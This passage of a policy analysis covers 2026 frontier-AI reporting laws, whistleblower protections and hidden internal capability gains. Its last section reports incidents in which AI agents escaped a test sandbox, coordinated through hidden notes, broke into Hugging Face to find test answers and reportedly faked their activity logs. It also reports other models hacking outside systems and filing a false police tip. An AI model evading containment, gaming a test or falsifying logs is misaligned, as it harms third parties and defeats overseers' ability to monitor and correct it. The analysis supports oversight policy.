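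Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* gives January 1, 2027 as its effective date. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, developers must report incidents to the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General within 72 hours. They must also send their internal-use summaries to the agency every three months, unless it agrees to a different schedule.

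Illinois will not require developers to publish a framework or undergo annual audits until 2028, but its clause on summaries has no such delay. For the first year, then, Illinois seems to require summaries of risk assessments without requiring a framework that says how to make them. This should matter little for companies that already have a framework under California's law.

Both states exempt the reports from their freedom of information laws. Both allow fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

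### The European Union

The EU's AI Act covers more models because its threshold is a tenth of the American one. Its safety requirements apply to any company that has used at least 10^25 operations to train a model deployed in the EU, unless the European AI Office grants a waiver. A code of practice explains how to comply. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a METR guide for developers' staff, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the companies that have signed the code's safety chapter. Meta declined, so it has to show that it complies with the Act in another way. The European Commission was due to start enforcing the code in August 2026.

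The code gives companies two days to report serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The theft of a model's weights counts as a serious breach even if nobody gets hurt, so the code would cover the theft that California's definition leaves out.

European incident reports should also be more informative, because they must analyse the root cause and describe the chain of events. If a model had broken into a well-defended system, the company would find it hard to explain how without revealing something about the model's skill. The company must also send an update at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

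The code still does little to expose internal use when nothing goes wrong. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they reach the market, and a developer could argue that this excludes a model it uses only for its own research. The code requires a company to describe how a model has been used in a report it prepares when it puts the model on the market, so a company that never sells the model may never have to prepare that report.

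### A faster research model under each law

The table sets out the main reporting duties.

| Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| **California:** critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life or of serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour duty, an appropriate authority such as the police | Anonymised, combined information each year from 2027 |
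| **California:** assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule that the developer sets | Office of Emergency Services | Nothing |
| **New York:** critical safety incident | 72 hours; 24 hours in the same emergencies | Office in the Department of Financial Services; an appropriate authority in emergencies | Anonymised, combined information each year from 2028 |
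| **New York:** assessment of internal-use risk | Every three months, or a schedule that the office accepts | The same office | Only what the office adds to its annual report |
| **Illinois:** critical safety incident | 72 hours; 24 hours in the same emergencies | Emergency management agency and Attorney General; an appropriate authority in emergencies | Anonymised, combined information each year from 2029 |
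| **Illinois:** assessment of internal-use risk | Every three months, or a schedule that the agency accepts | Emergency management agency | Only what the agency adds to its annual report |
| **EU code:** serious incident | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | European AI Office | No routine publication |

Suppose a large developer trains a model with more than 10^26 operations and finds that it doubles the speed of the company's research. Staff use the model every day, but the company never releases it. The model harms nobody and stays within its controls.

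No incident rule applies in any of the four jurisdictions, because there has been no incident. No state requires a public report on the model, because the company has not deployed it. Only the requirements for internal-use summaries could still apply.

The contents of the summaries depend on how the developer thinks about risk. Faster research is not on the states' list of catastrophic dangers. A cautious company might reason that doubling the speed of research would soon produce models able to help build weapons or escape control, and assess its model on that basis. California would then get a summary within about three months, though it might not mention the doubling. A less cautious company might test its model only for skill with weapons and hacking, and find and report no material change. Both companies would obey the law, and the public would learn nothing from either unless officials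 in New York or Illinois chose to mention the subject in an annual report.

A company can bind itself to do more. If it promised in its SB 53 framework to tell the public about any model that doubled the pace of research, staying silent would be a violation. But a company that planned to hide such a gain probably wouldn't make that promise.

The case also changes the earlier deterrence example, which assumed incident reports had a 10% chance of exposing a gain. For a harmless model, that chance is close to zero. With the original number of willing insiders, the detection probability falls from 52% to 46%. Doubling each insider's chance of reporting no longer deters the company from staying silent, because its expected loss is about 96, less than the 100 it gains.

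### Proposals for what companies should disclose

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, describes the law as a way to gather evidence for later policy. The law relies on companies to manage risks and disclose their evidence, while the government checks their claims. The report concludes that California still needs to ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents and to prepare for recursive self-improvement, in which AI fully automates the research that produces better AI. Internal-use summaries are an obvious place to look for early signs of this, but only if they contain something officials can measure.

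Charnock and colleagues offer the most detailed list of what to include, and they intend it for both public documents and the confidential reports that the new laws require. For capabilities, they would have each developer say

- how its internal models relate to its public ones, for example whether they belong to the same family;
- how the internal models score on a few public benchmarks relevant to automating AI research, such as RE-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro;
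- what share of the computing power for running models internally goes to the models in its internal deployments, averaged over the previous month;
- broadly, where the internal models are much stronger than the public ones, for example in hacking.

They also want to know how companies use the models. A developer would list the kinds of work it gives them and say whether they usually run without human steering for seconds, minutes, hours or days. It would report what proportion of changes to its training systems a human expert reviews. Other questions cover safeguards, forbidden uses, and roughly how many employees have access, which would help someone estimate how likely a leak was.

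For the model that doubles research speed, the question about differences from public models would be the most revealing, because it directly concerns a capability gain. It is also the vaguest, so a company could give an answer that reveals little. The figures on computing power and human review are harder to misrepresent. If a developer moved much of its computing power to a new internal model and let it work unsupervised for days, an official could infer that the model was capable, whatever the company wrote about it. Charnock and colleagues draw on a similar idea from Chan and others (2026), who suggest that shifts of computing power and staff towards internal use can show how quickly AI is taking over research.

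None of these measures is reliable alone. Computing power might shift because a company has bought more chips or lost customers. Charnock and colleagues warn that complex benchmarks are costly to run well and that the strongest models may be close to the maximum score. They do not ask for a direct estimate of how much faster research has become, but regulators should request one, along with the method behind it, since Anthropic's policy already uses a doubled rate of progress as a test. The estimate would be rough, but officials could use a rise from one report to the next to decide where to investigate.

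Charnock and colleagues suggest reporting benchmark scores after each major update to an internal model or every 90 days, whichever comes first. A major update would then be enough to prompt a report, even without an accident or a finding of catastrophic risk. They think the burden would be modest because developers already publish such scores when they release models. The company would still decide what counted as a major update.

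### Whether federal law will replace the state rules

Federal law can override SB 53, and several proposals in Congress in 2026 would have done so. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would suspend some state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes these as laws "targeting the development of AI models". In return, large developers would have to address and disclose catastrophic risks.

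In July, Obernolte and Scott Franklin, another Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among the original cosponsors. *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026) reports that the act would set uniform national standards for incident reports, independent audits and assessments of catastrophic risk, to avoid a patchwork of state rules. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a Senate draft that would also override state AI laws and give the federal government power to block unsafe models.

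Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). On November 19, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the SAFE AI Act, which would require safety frameworks and incident reports but let states go further (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The sponsors were still working on the bill's text. By early December none of these proposals had become law, so the state rules stood.

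Even if federal law does not override theirs, each state can let developers follow a federal incident-reporting rule instead of its own, as long as the federal rule is at least roughly as strict. New York would still require copies of the reports, and Illinois would accept only a federal rule that includes comparable audits.

The internal-use summaries matter more than the incident rules for exposing hidden capability gains. A federal law that overrode the state laws without requiring summaries could leave officials less informed, even if it matched the states' incident rules. Congress could instead keep the summary requirement and add rules on what the summaries must contain, which no state has yet set.

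## What the law lets AI employees reveal

State officials may need an employee to tell them when a developer's confidential risk summary is false. California protects any employee who reports this kind of violation to the government. It also protects some employees who report a catastrophic danger even when no law has been broken. But neither California nor federal law protects someone simply for revealing that a model has become much stronger.

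### How whistleblower laws work

Most American employers can dismiss staff for almost any reason. Whistleblower laws make exceptions, but only for certain workers who report certain subjects to certain people or agencies. California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of its Labor Code, is typical. It protects employees in any industry who have reasonable cause to believe that someone has broken the law and who tell a government agency, a manager, or a colleague with the authority to investigate. Employees keep this protection if they turn out to be wrong, as long as their belief was reasonable. They probably lose it if they go to a newspaper instead, even if they are right. Employees can sue for damages if their employer retaliates, for example by firing or demoting them.

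The United States has no general federal law protecting whistleblowers in the private sector. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) explains that federal law usually protects only reports of specific kinds of wrongdoing, and that warnings about AI safety rarely qualify. Staff at listed companies, such as Google and now Anthropic, can report suspected securities fraud to federal regulators or Congress. But a company that doesn't disclose a better model has not necessarily misled its investors.

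### Danger without lawbreaking

*Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) used an imaginary company to show how conduct can be dangerous without being clearly illegal. The company's new model beats every competitor, but a routine safety test shows that users could get it to carry out cyberattacks that cripple critical infrastructure and cause tens of millions of dollars in damage. The company adds weak safeguards and misrepresents the test results in public. An employee then gives the real results to the government in confidence. Bullock and Arnold doubted that the law would protect this employee, because it was far from clear that the company had broken the law.

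SB 53's later ban on false statements might not cover this case either. Tens of millions of dollars in damage is far below the act's threshold for catastrophic risk, though the attacks could still qualify if they endangered enough lives.

A hidden capability gain can be harder still to report, because there may be no false statement and no alarming test result. An employee can report it as a violation of SB 53 only if the company has also broken one of the act's rules, for instance by

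- giving the state or the public a materially false account of catastrophic risk;
- failing to send the state a summary of a risk assessment it has made;
- breaking its published safety framework, perhaps by skipping a test it had promised to run on internal models.

The employee therefore needs to know about the violation as well as the capability gain. Engineers who use a model every day may never see what the company has told the state about it. When a company limits who sees the summaries it gives the state, fewer employees have grounds for a protected report.

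### Who SB 53 protects

SB 53 extended protection to reports of danger, but only for a "covered employee". Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines this as an employee "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents".

A court could read SB 53's definition of a covered employee broadly or narrowly, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. The theft of a model's weights can be a critical safety incident, so a broad reading might include everyone with some responsibility for information security, while a narrow one might include only the safety staff who work on catastrophic risks. Employees may not find out which reading is right until a court decides the case of someone who has already lost their job.

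*California § 1107.1* (Counsel Stack, 2025) protects a covered employee who has reasonable cause to believe either that the developer has violated SB 53's transparency rules or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety. The danger must result from a catastrophic risk. LawAI points out that a risk of 49 deaths might not qualify, and neither might hundreds of deaths spread over separate incidents. New York's general whistleblower law, by contrast, covers significant harm to even one person.

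A covered employee can report concerns to the state's Attorney General, a "federal authority", a manager, or another covered employee with the power to investigate. LawAI warns that "federal authority" may not include members of Congress. The list omits the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the internal-use summaries. Employees can report a violation to that office under the general law, because it is a government agency, but they have no clear protection if they warn the office about a danger that breaks no law.

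Employees who are not "covered" can still rely on the general law to report violations of SB 53. An engineer who knows that a summary is false can therefore tell the Attorney General, whatever their job title. Contractors have neither protection.

The narrow scope also limits deterrence. In the earlier example with 200 insiders, doubling everyone's chance of reporting raised the probability of at least one report from 33% to 55%. If only 40 of them were covered employees, and only their chance doubled, the probability would rise to 38%.

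### The anonymous channel and the remedies

Large developers must give covered employees a "reasonable" way to report dangers and violations anonymously inside the company. The company must send monthly updates to the person who made the report. Every quarter, it must also share the reports with its officers and directors, except those accused in the report. This could help if executives had hidden a capability gain from the board, but it would do little if the directors already knew and approved.

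Employees can use SB 53's anonymous reporting channel if they act in good faith, but they are protected from retaliation only if they have reasonable cause for their concern. LawAI notes that someone who reports an honest suspicion without reasonable cause could lose their anonymity and then their job, and have no claim under the act. The act does not explicitly stop a company from trying to identify an anonymous employee, and doing so may be easy if few people can use the channel.

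The rules in court favour the employee, who need only show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by the higher standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have done the same without the report. A judge can issue a temporary order against the company and keep it in force during an appeal. In deciding whether to issue the order, the judge must consider whether the retaliation would frighten other staff. An employee who wins can also recover legal fees.

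The fines for retaliation are small, with a maximum of $10,000 per violation according to LawAI. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) mentions penalties of up to $1 million, but that figure comes from SB 53's transparency rules, not its section on retaliation, so the lower one is probably right. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) cites self-reported median pay of about $557,000 a year for engineers at Anthropic. The maximum fine is less than one week of that pay, and a lawsuit by the employee is a greater risk to the company.

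A report may achieve little even if the law protects the employee who makes it. According to LawAI, the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene if no one has broken the law. Covered employees' reports are exempt from public records requests, so the public will have to rely on the annual summaries that the Attorney General must publish from January 2027.

### Why California narrowed its protections

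Early drafts of SB 53 would have protected contractors, board members and every employee. The San Francisco Public Press found that legislators replaced dozens of lines between September 2 and 5, 2025, shortly before the bill passed. The governor's expert group had recommended protecting contractors and third parties.

Sunny Gandhi of Encode, which co-sponsored the bill, defended the narrower version. Gandhi told the San Francisco Public Press that AI companies had expressed concern about bad publicity and leaked trade secrets. Gandhi also said that if too many people were protected, many more might use the protection unfairly. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, could not recall the reasons for the late changes.

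Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a group that had supported an early draft, objected that an employee would need "a crystal ball" to predict harm on the required scale. The Signals Network, which supports whistleblowers, also criticised the narrower scope.

The trade-secret argument is a weak reason to leave out contractors, who already see the secrets. SB 53 also protects only reports made inside the company or to the authorities, not leaks to competitors or the press. The worry about unfair complaints is more serious, because a company could lose time and money on each one even if officials dismissed it. But SB 53 already denies protection to the weakest complaints by requiring reasonable cause.

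A covered employee can report a foreseeable catastrophic danger before any harm occurs, so the San Francisco Public Press overstates the law's limits when it suggests that protection mostly begins after someone has been hurt. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident do require harm, but that definition mainly determines who counts as a covered employee.

Another amendment may have mattered as much for hidden gains as the removal of contractors. An analysis by the California State Assembly lists both changes. The second took developers' risk assessments for internal models out of the public disclosure rules and replaced them with confidential summaries. If the assessments had stayed public, any employee could have compared them with what they saw at work.

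### The federal bill

The main federal proposal would protect many warnings about dangers that break no law. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) in May 2025 with cosponsors from both parties. It would protect current and former employees who report a violation of law or a company's failure to respond to a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security. The bill sets no minimum number of deaths for a danger to qualify. Bullock and Arnold write that it also covers security flaws that could let outsiders steal a model's weights or a company's algorithms.

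The bill described in LegisLetter's *S. 1792* would protect AI employees who report to Congress, the Justice Department or their own manager. Those who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back and receive double their lost pay. The bill does not protect disclosures to the media.

It would help an employee who discovers that an unreleased model has become very good at hacking, because they could point to a specific danger without proving that it might cost $1 billion. A model that only speeds up research would remain a difficult case. Bullock and Arnold expect that fears about highly speculative future harms would probably not qualify.

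The bill was still in committee in June 2026. That month, Grassley and the Democratic senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, this time covering contractors too. Sayidali and colleagues called the amendment the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote.

Other proposals would do less to expose hidden gains. Obernolte and Trahan's June draft, the Great American AI Act, covers contractors, but DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that it protects only reports of violations of federal law. In October, three House members introduced a bill to protect whistleblowers at companies under the Federal Trade Commission's jurisdiction, which covers unfair and deceptive business practices (Office of Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky's *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers*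 (2026)). The bill could help an employee whose company lied to customers, but a company can hide a stronger model without deceiving customers of its public one.

Whistleblower protections have not been the top priority even for groups that want strict AI laws. A coalition letter to Senate leaders in September, published by ARI (2026), listed them as deserving attention but left them out of its minimum demands. California's rules now look less likely to be overridden by federal law than they did in the summer. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that none of the three main frontier AI bills before Congress in early December would override stronger state laws.

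### The European Union

The EU's Whistleblower Directive protects a much wider group than SB 53, including contractors, volunteers, job applicants and former staff. Since August 2026 it has applied to reports of breaches of the AI Act. In November 2025, the European AI Office, which supervises the most capable models, opened an online tool for reporting suspected breaches anonymously. People could use the tool for about eight months before they had this protection.

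Ganz and Koch praise the Directive's deadlines, which require the authority to acknowledge a report within seven days and give substantive feedback within three months. They argue that people often stay silent because they expect nobody to act. The Directive also protects some disclosures to the press, for example if the authorities fail to act in time or the public faces imminent danger.

But the report must concern a breach of EU law. The AI Act may not cover a model that a company uses only for its own research, so an employee worried about such a model might have no breach to report. Someone in San Francisco can send the AI Office a tip, but if their employer fires them for it, they will probably have to rely on American law.

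### Trade secrets and confidentiality agreements

Evidence of a capability gain is often a trade secret. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives people, including contractors, immunity under trade-secret law if they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law.

Legal protection from lawsuits over revealing technical details does not clearly cover reports of dangers that break no law. A covered employee in California could report such a danger to the Attorney General and keep their protection at work, yet still fear a lawsuit over the technical details in the report. The safest course may be to describe what the model can do and leave out how the company trained it.

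Confidentiality agreements can silence people even when no court would enforce them, because employees often don't know that the agreements are unenforceable. Sayidali and colleagues cite a government study from March 2026 that found this effect. They criticise the federal bills for helping employees only after they have spoken. The SEC, by contrast, can punish a company just for imposing a silencing agreement, and one such case ended in an $18 million penalty. SB 53 also forbids developers from making such agreements with covered employees, but it has no comparable penalty.

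Shares can put more pressure on employees to stay silent than a contract can. Ganz and Koch report that 44–57% of Anthropic engineers' pay comes from equity. Employees of private companies often cannot sell their shares until the company arranges a sale, so a whistleblower might keep the shares but lose the chance to sell them. OpenAI made this kind of threat explicit in its 2024 exit agreements, which put departing employees' equity at risk if they refused to sign. Ganz and Koch think courts would probably let a whistleblower recover lost equity, but they want that right written into law.

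### Companies' own policies

The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a non-profit that Koch founded, runs a campaign called Publish Your Policies, which asks AI companies to make their internal whistleblowing rules public. SB 53 requires large developers to have a reporting channel but doesn't require them to publish the rules for it. In 2024, OpenAI published its policy for raising concerns. Anthropic describes its internal channel in its public safety policy.

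A published policy lets people compare employers before they take a job, and lets outsiders check who receives the reports. Employees can also quote it if the company breaks it, though publication doesn't prove that the company follows it. Ganz and Koch recommend that the board run the channel, independently of executives and company lawyers, and that employees be able to report to the board directly. This independence matters because executives may be the people hiding a capability gain.

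### Three people who know the same secret

Suppose a developer in San Francisco has an unreleased model that doubles the speed of its research and can break into well-defended networks on its own. The company's tests suggest the model could cause over $1 billion in damage. In its summary to the state, the company claims that its internal models are no more dangerous than its public ones.

A safety researcher helped test the model and has read the summary. An infrastructure engineer has seen the model in use and heard about the summary from a colleague. A contractor hired to attack the model has watched it break into a test network. The table shows each person's position under California law if they act on what they know.

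| Who | Employer | State | Congress | Journalist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety researcher | Protected; can use the anonymous channel | Protected for reporting the danger to the Attorney General, or the false summary to any state agency | Uncertain | No clear protection |
| Infrastructure engineer | Protected for reporting the false summary | Protected for reporting the false summary; for the danger only if a "covered employee" | Uncertain | No clear protection |
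| Contractor | Not protected | Not protected from losing the work; immunity under trade-secret law for a confidential report of a suspected violation | The same immunity may apply | No clear protection |

The engineer's protection is uncertain because a colleague's remark may not amount to reasonable cause. The contractor could argue in court that long, full-time work for one company made them an employee. They would have a better chance in New York, where the state's general law covers contractors, and covers dangers even when no law is broken. A congressional committee inquiry would reduce the uncertainty about Congress for the researcher and the engineer, because California's general law protects employees who give evidence of a violation to a public body conducting an inquiry.

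Now suppose the model only speeds up research and the summary is accurate but vague. The company has broken no law, so the engineer's report would not be protected. The researcher would have to argue that faster research posed a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, and could lose if a court found the link too speculative. All three could breach their confidentiality agreements by telling the state something true and important.

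### Proposals for better laws

Ganz and Koch would protect reports of any danger to public safety, health or national security, however the danger arises. They would protect contractors, outside evaluators and people who help a whistleblower. They would set fines as a share of revenue and subject managers who retaliate to criminal penalties. They propose temporary permission to stay in the United States for foreign staff, who could lose their right to remain along with their jobs. They describe protection for disclosures to the public as unprecedented in American law and do not recommend it.

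Sayidali and colleagues add that the law should cover unpaid testers, whose access a company can cut off when they find something inconvenient. This would help expose hidden gains only if the testers had access to the internal model.

These changes would protect more people and more kinds of warning, but a whistleblower would still have to show a danger or a violation. Legislators could close this gap by protecting confidential reports to a named state office about any large capability gain that a developer has left out of its risk summary. The employee would need evidence of what the model can do, but would not have to predict how many people it might kill. Protecting only reports to that office would address much of the concern about trade secrets, though the office would need its own technical experts to judge the reports.

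## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident as a test of reporting rules

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. An unreleased OpenAI model was responsible for most of this activity. Outsiders learned about the model only because of the break-in. State officials say California's reporting law did not apply, and OpenAI disclosed its role voluntarily after Hugging Face had announced the attack.

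### From the first warnings to the technical report

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop its models from hacking, to measure the models' full ability. The agents were supposed to stay in a sandbox, an isolated environment without internet access, but they got out, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke in to look for them.

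The table draws mainly on the technical report that OpenAI published on August 26.

| Date | What happened | Who noticed at the time |
|---|---|---|
| May 8–26 | Agents in training leave notes for one another in an internal software store, and some find a way onto the internet | One OpenAI team saw part of it |
| June 26–27 | Agents take administrator control of the store | A monitoring tool raised an alert, but on-call staff let the test continue |
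| July 4–7 | The agents' activity knocks out the store; OpenAI takes it offline, makes repairs and resumes its hacking tests | OpenAI's incident responders |
| July 8–13 | Agents find a new way out and break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces an attack by an autonomous AI agent, without naming a model | The public |
| July 19–20 | A new alert leads OpenAI to discover its agents' part in the attack | OpenAI |
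| July 21 | OpenAI admits that its models were responsible | The public |
| August 26 | OpenAI's technical report attributes most of the activity to an internal-only research model | The public |

OpenAI was slow to realise that it was the attacker. On July 17 it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face again because its investigators had found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of the attack. The blogger Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, called this his favourite detail.

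Eight weeks passed between the agents' first internet access through the store and OpenAI's admission, but the company went public within about a day of linking the attack to its agents. Most of the delay occurred because OpenAI did not notice what the models were doing or did not see why it mattered. Even in early July, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know how significant the agents' messages to each other were. SB 53's 15-day deadline runs from the discovery of an incident, so it would not have shortened this delay.

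### What outsiders learned about the unreleased model

Hugging Face could not identify the attacker in its July 16 notice about the attack. It reported more than 17,000 automated actions within hours and said they matched the "agentic attacker" that the industry had been predicting, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

Five days later, OpenAI (2026) attributed the attack to GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model". On July 28 it corrected this description, saying the second model was an internal research prototype that it had never intended to release. The difference matters because a prototype that stays inside the company might never get a public report under SB 53.

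OpenAI released the details gradually. In late July it promised a technical report but gave no date, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). The later report described the prototype as similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, so an outsider who tracked only the size of OpenAI's models would have had no warning. According to the report, the prototype's training aimed to make it more persistent and better at working with other agents. Only a few staff had used it. The report's description of the prototype gives no test scores.

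The attack showed more about the model's abilities. In under 13 hours, the agents went from running code on one part of Hugging Face's systems to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines. They found previously unknown security flaws, shared tools and settled conflicts between their plans. Mission Local reported that about 1,200 agents found the message board and 700 joined the attack.

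It is hard to tell from this how strong the prototype was. Some of the agents' success may have come from weak containment, their large numbers or the missing safeguards. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol reproduced one of the attack techniques and read some private data, but Hugging Face's systems blocked their attempts to get further. This suggests the prototype was better at hacking. However, the two models did not face the same task under the same conditions, and the GPT-5.6 Sol agents could use information that others had posted. Outsiders could tell there was a release gap, but not how large it was.

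They learned even this much only because the model attacked a company that noticed and publicly disclosed the attack. If the prototype had earned a record score without leaving its sandbox, there would have been no victim to report it. Victims also do not always notice. Anthropic reported in July that its own models had broken into three organisations during tests, and two of them said they had not detected it, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*. The Hugging Face case shows that an accident can expose an unreleased model, but nobody can estimate from it how often that happens.

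### Why California did not require a report

On August 10, a California State Assembly committee held a hearing on the attack. Jonathan Snow, an official at the Office of Emergency Services, said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Three of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident require injury, death or catastrophic damage, none of which the attack had caused, so only the fourth, which covers deception, could have applied.

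Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, compared the attack with each part of that clause and concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report.

The clause's first condition is that a model used "deceptive techniques" against its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The agents had bypassed their restrictions, but when Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide it. Stronger evidence came on August 26, when the non-profits METR and Redwood Research published their review of the incident. According to Mission Local, they found that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. Snow gave his view on August 10, before the review was published.

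The deception must also happen outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". KQED took this to mean that SB 53 excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exception more narrowly, and their reading is more convincing. OpenAI designed the test to elicit hacking skill on set tasks, not deception or an attack on a real company, so the exception probably does not apply.

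The last condition, that the deception demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk", is the hardest to meet. Arnold and Llerena argue that better hacking raises the possible consequences of a model's actions, but so do most improvements in AI. The attack also did far less harm than the law's definition of catastrophic risk requires. But autonomous cyberattacks are one of the dangers the definition lists, and OpenAI wrote that the incident implied that hacking abilities seen in tests "do apply in real-world settings". Once the faked logs became known, the case for a mandatory report became reasonable, though still uncertain.

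A developer may need to investigate for weeks before it can tell whether its model was deceptive or has become more dangerous. Arnold and Llerena object that the law therefore requires a report only after an investigation has reached its conclusions, and argue that the report should prompt officials to investigate.

Even a mandatory report would have given officials little new information, because OpenAI's public statement of July 21 already contained most of what SB 53's form requires. The requirement would make more difference at a company that preferred not to disclose an incident.

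The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 is not meant to cover every security problem at an AI company. That is a weak reason to exclude an attack by the developer's own model, though it is a reasonable one for excluding a stolen laptop or a phishing email. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the hearing, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53.

### The EU's broader wording

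In Europe, by contrast, OpenAI had to report the attack, according to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Hannes Bastians and Herbosch, 2026). OpenAI told the European AI Office about it.

The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report a "serious incident". The Act's code of practice covers a "serious cybersecurity breach" and sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage. Breaking into Hugging Face's systems and taking private data easily meets that description. Under California's wording, the same break-in counts only if someone is hurt, the damage is catastrophic, or the model's deception reveals a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

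Bastians and Herbosch warn that future incidents may fall outside the Act. This one involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale. If the prototype, which was not on sale, had acted alone, OpenAI could have argued that the Act's exclusion for research models applied. The European rule sets a sensible threshold for harm, but it could still miss the models that outsiders know least about.

### Other disclosures in 2026

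After the Hugging Face attack, other developers and testers reported incidents. In early August, the UK AI Security Institute and another testing organisation disclosed more cases in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic had tried, sometimes successfully, to break into outside systems, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

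Anthropic's search of its own records shows how easily a developer can miss an incident. The company found its first three break-ins by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what its models did in tests. It found a fourth in August, partly because it was gathering transcripts to share with METR, an outside group, and came across a set that the scan had missed. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had carried out this break-in in January, and it had gone unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a wider search of about 481 million transcripts, which found nothing else as severe.

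In September, *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026) cited unnamed sources who said that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. The figure is less alarming than it sounds because it includes failed attempts and some tests in which staff deliberately tried to make a model misbehave. Most of the incidents had caused no known harm outside the companies. In one adversarial test, which was impossible to complete without escaping the sandbox, Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape in 1.5% of runs. At that rate, a million runs would produce 15,000 attempts.

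A law that required a separate report on every escape attempt would overwhelm officials. If each report took an hour to read, 20,000 would occupy about ten people for a year. Arnold and Llerena suggest choosing which incidents to report by how much they would change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks. Their examples include unexpected events and signs of advanced ability in hacking or biology. This rule would have covered the Hugging Face attack because of the skill it revealed, even though nobody was hurt. Developers could summarise routine escape attempts in periodic reports.

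On October 9, Anthropic disclosed some less serious incidents in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). The models had exploited a basic software flaw, submitted forms they should not have, and worked around limits on access to data. Some of the websites involved belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic briefed the White House and notified the agencies, but did not name them publicly, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. It judged that the incidents had "minimal real-world impact".

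On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The police didn't know about it until Anthropic told them on October 7. They then found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached investigators, according to the Associated Press' *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They complained that Anthropic had left them uninformed for months (Landymore, *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip*, 2026).

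The false tip is a good argument for a deadline to notify anyone a model has affected. But it revealed no hidden capability gain, because Haiku 4.5 was already on sale and filling in a web form takes little skill. Most of the year's disclosures likewise showed that developers struggled to control and monitor their models, without revealing a hidden gain. The Hugging Face attack was an exception because it also revealed that one company had a model that was better at hacking than the public knew.

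### OpenAI's request for a stricter law

On August 21, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had lobbied against the year before. It wanted the law to require developers to monitor new models during training and testing for serious incidents, such as breaking into computer systems. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

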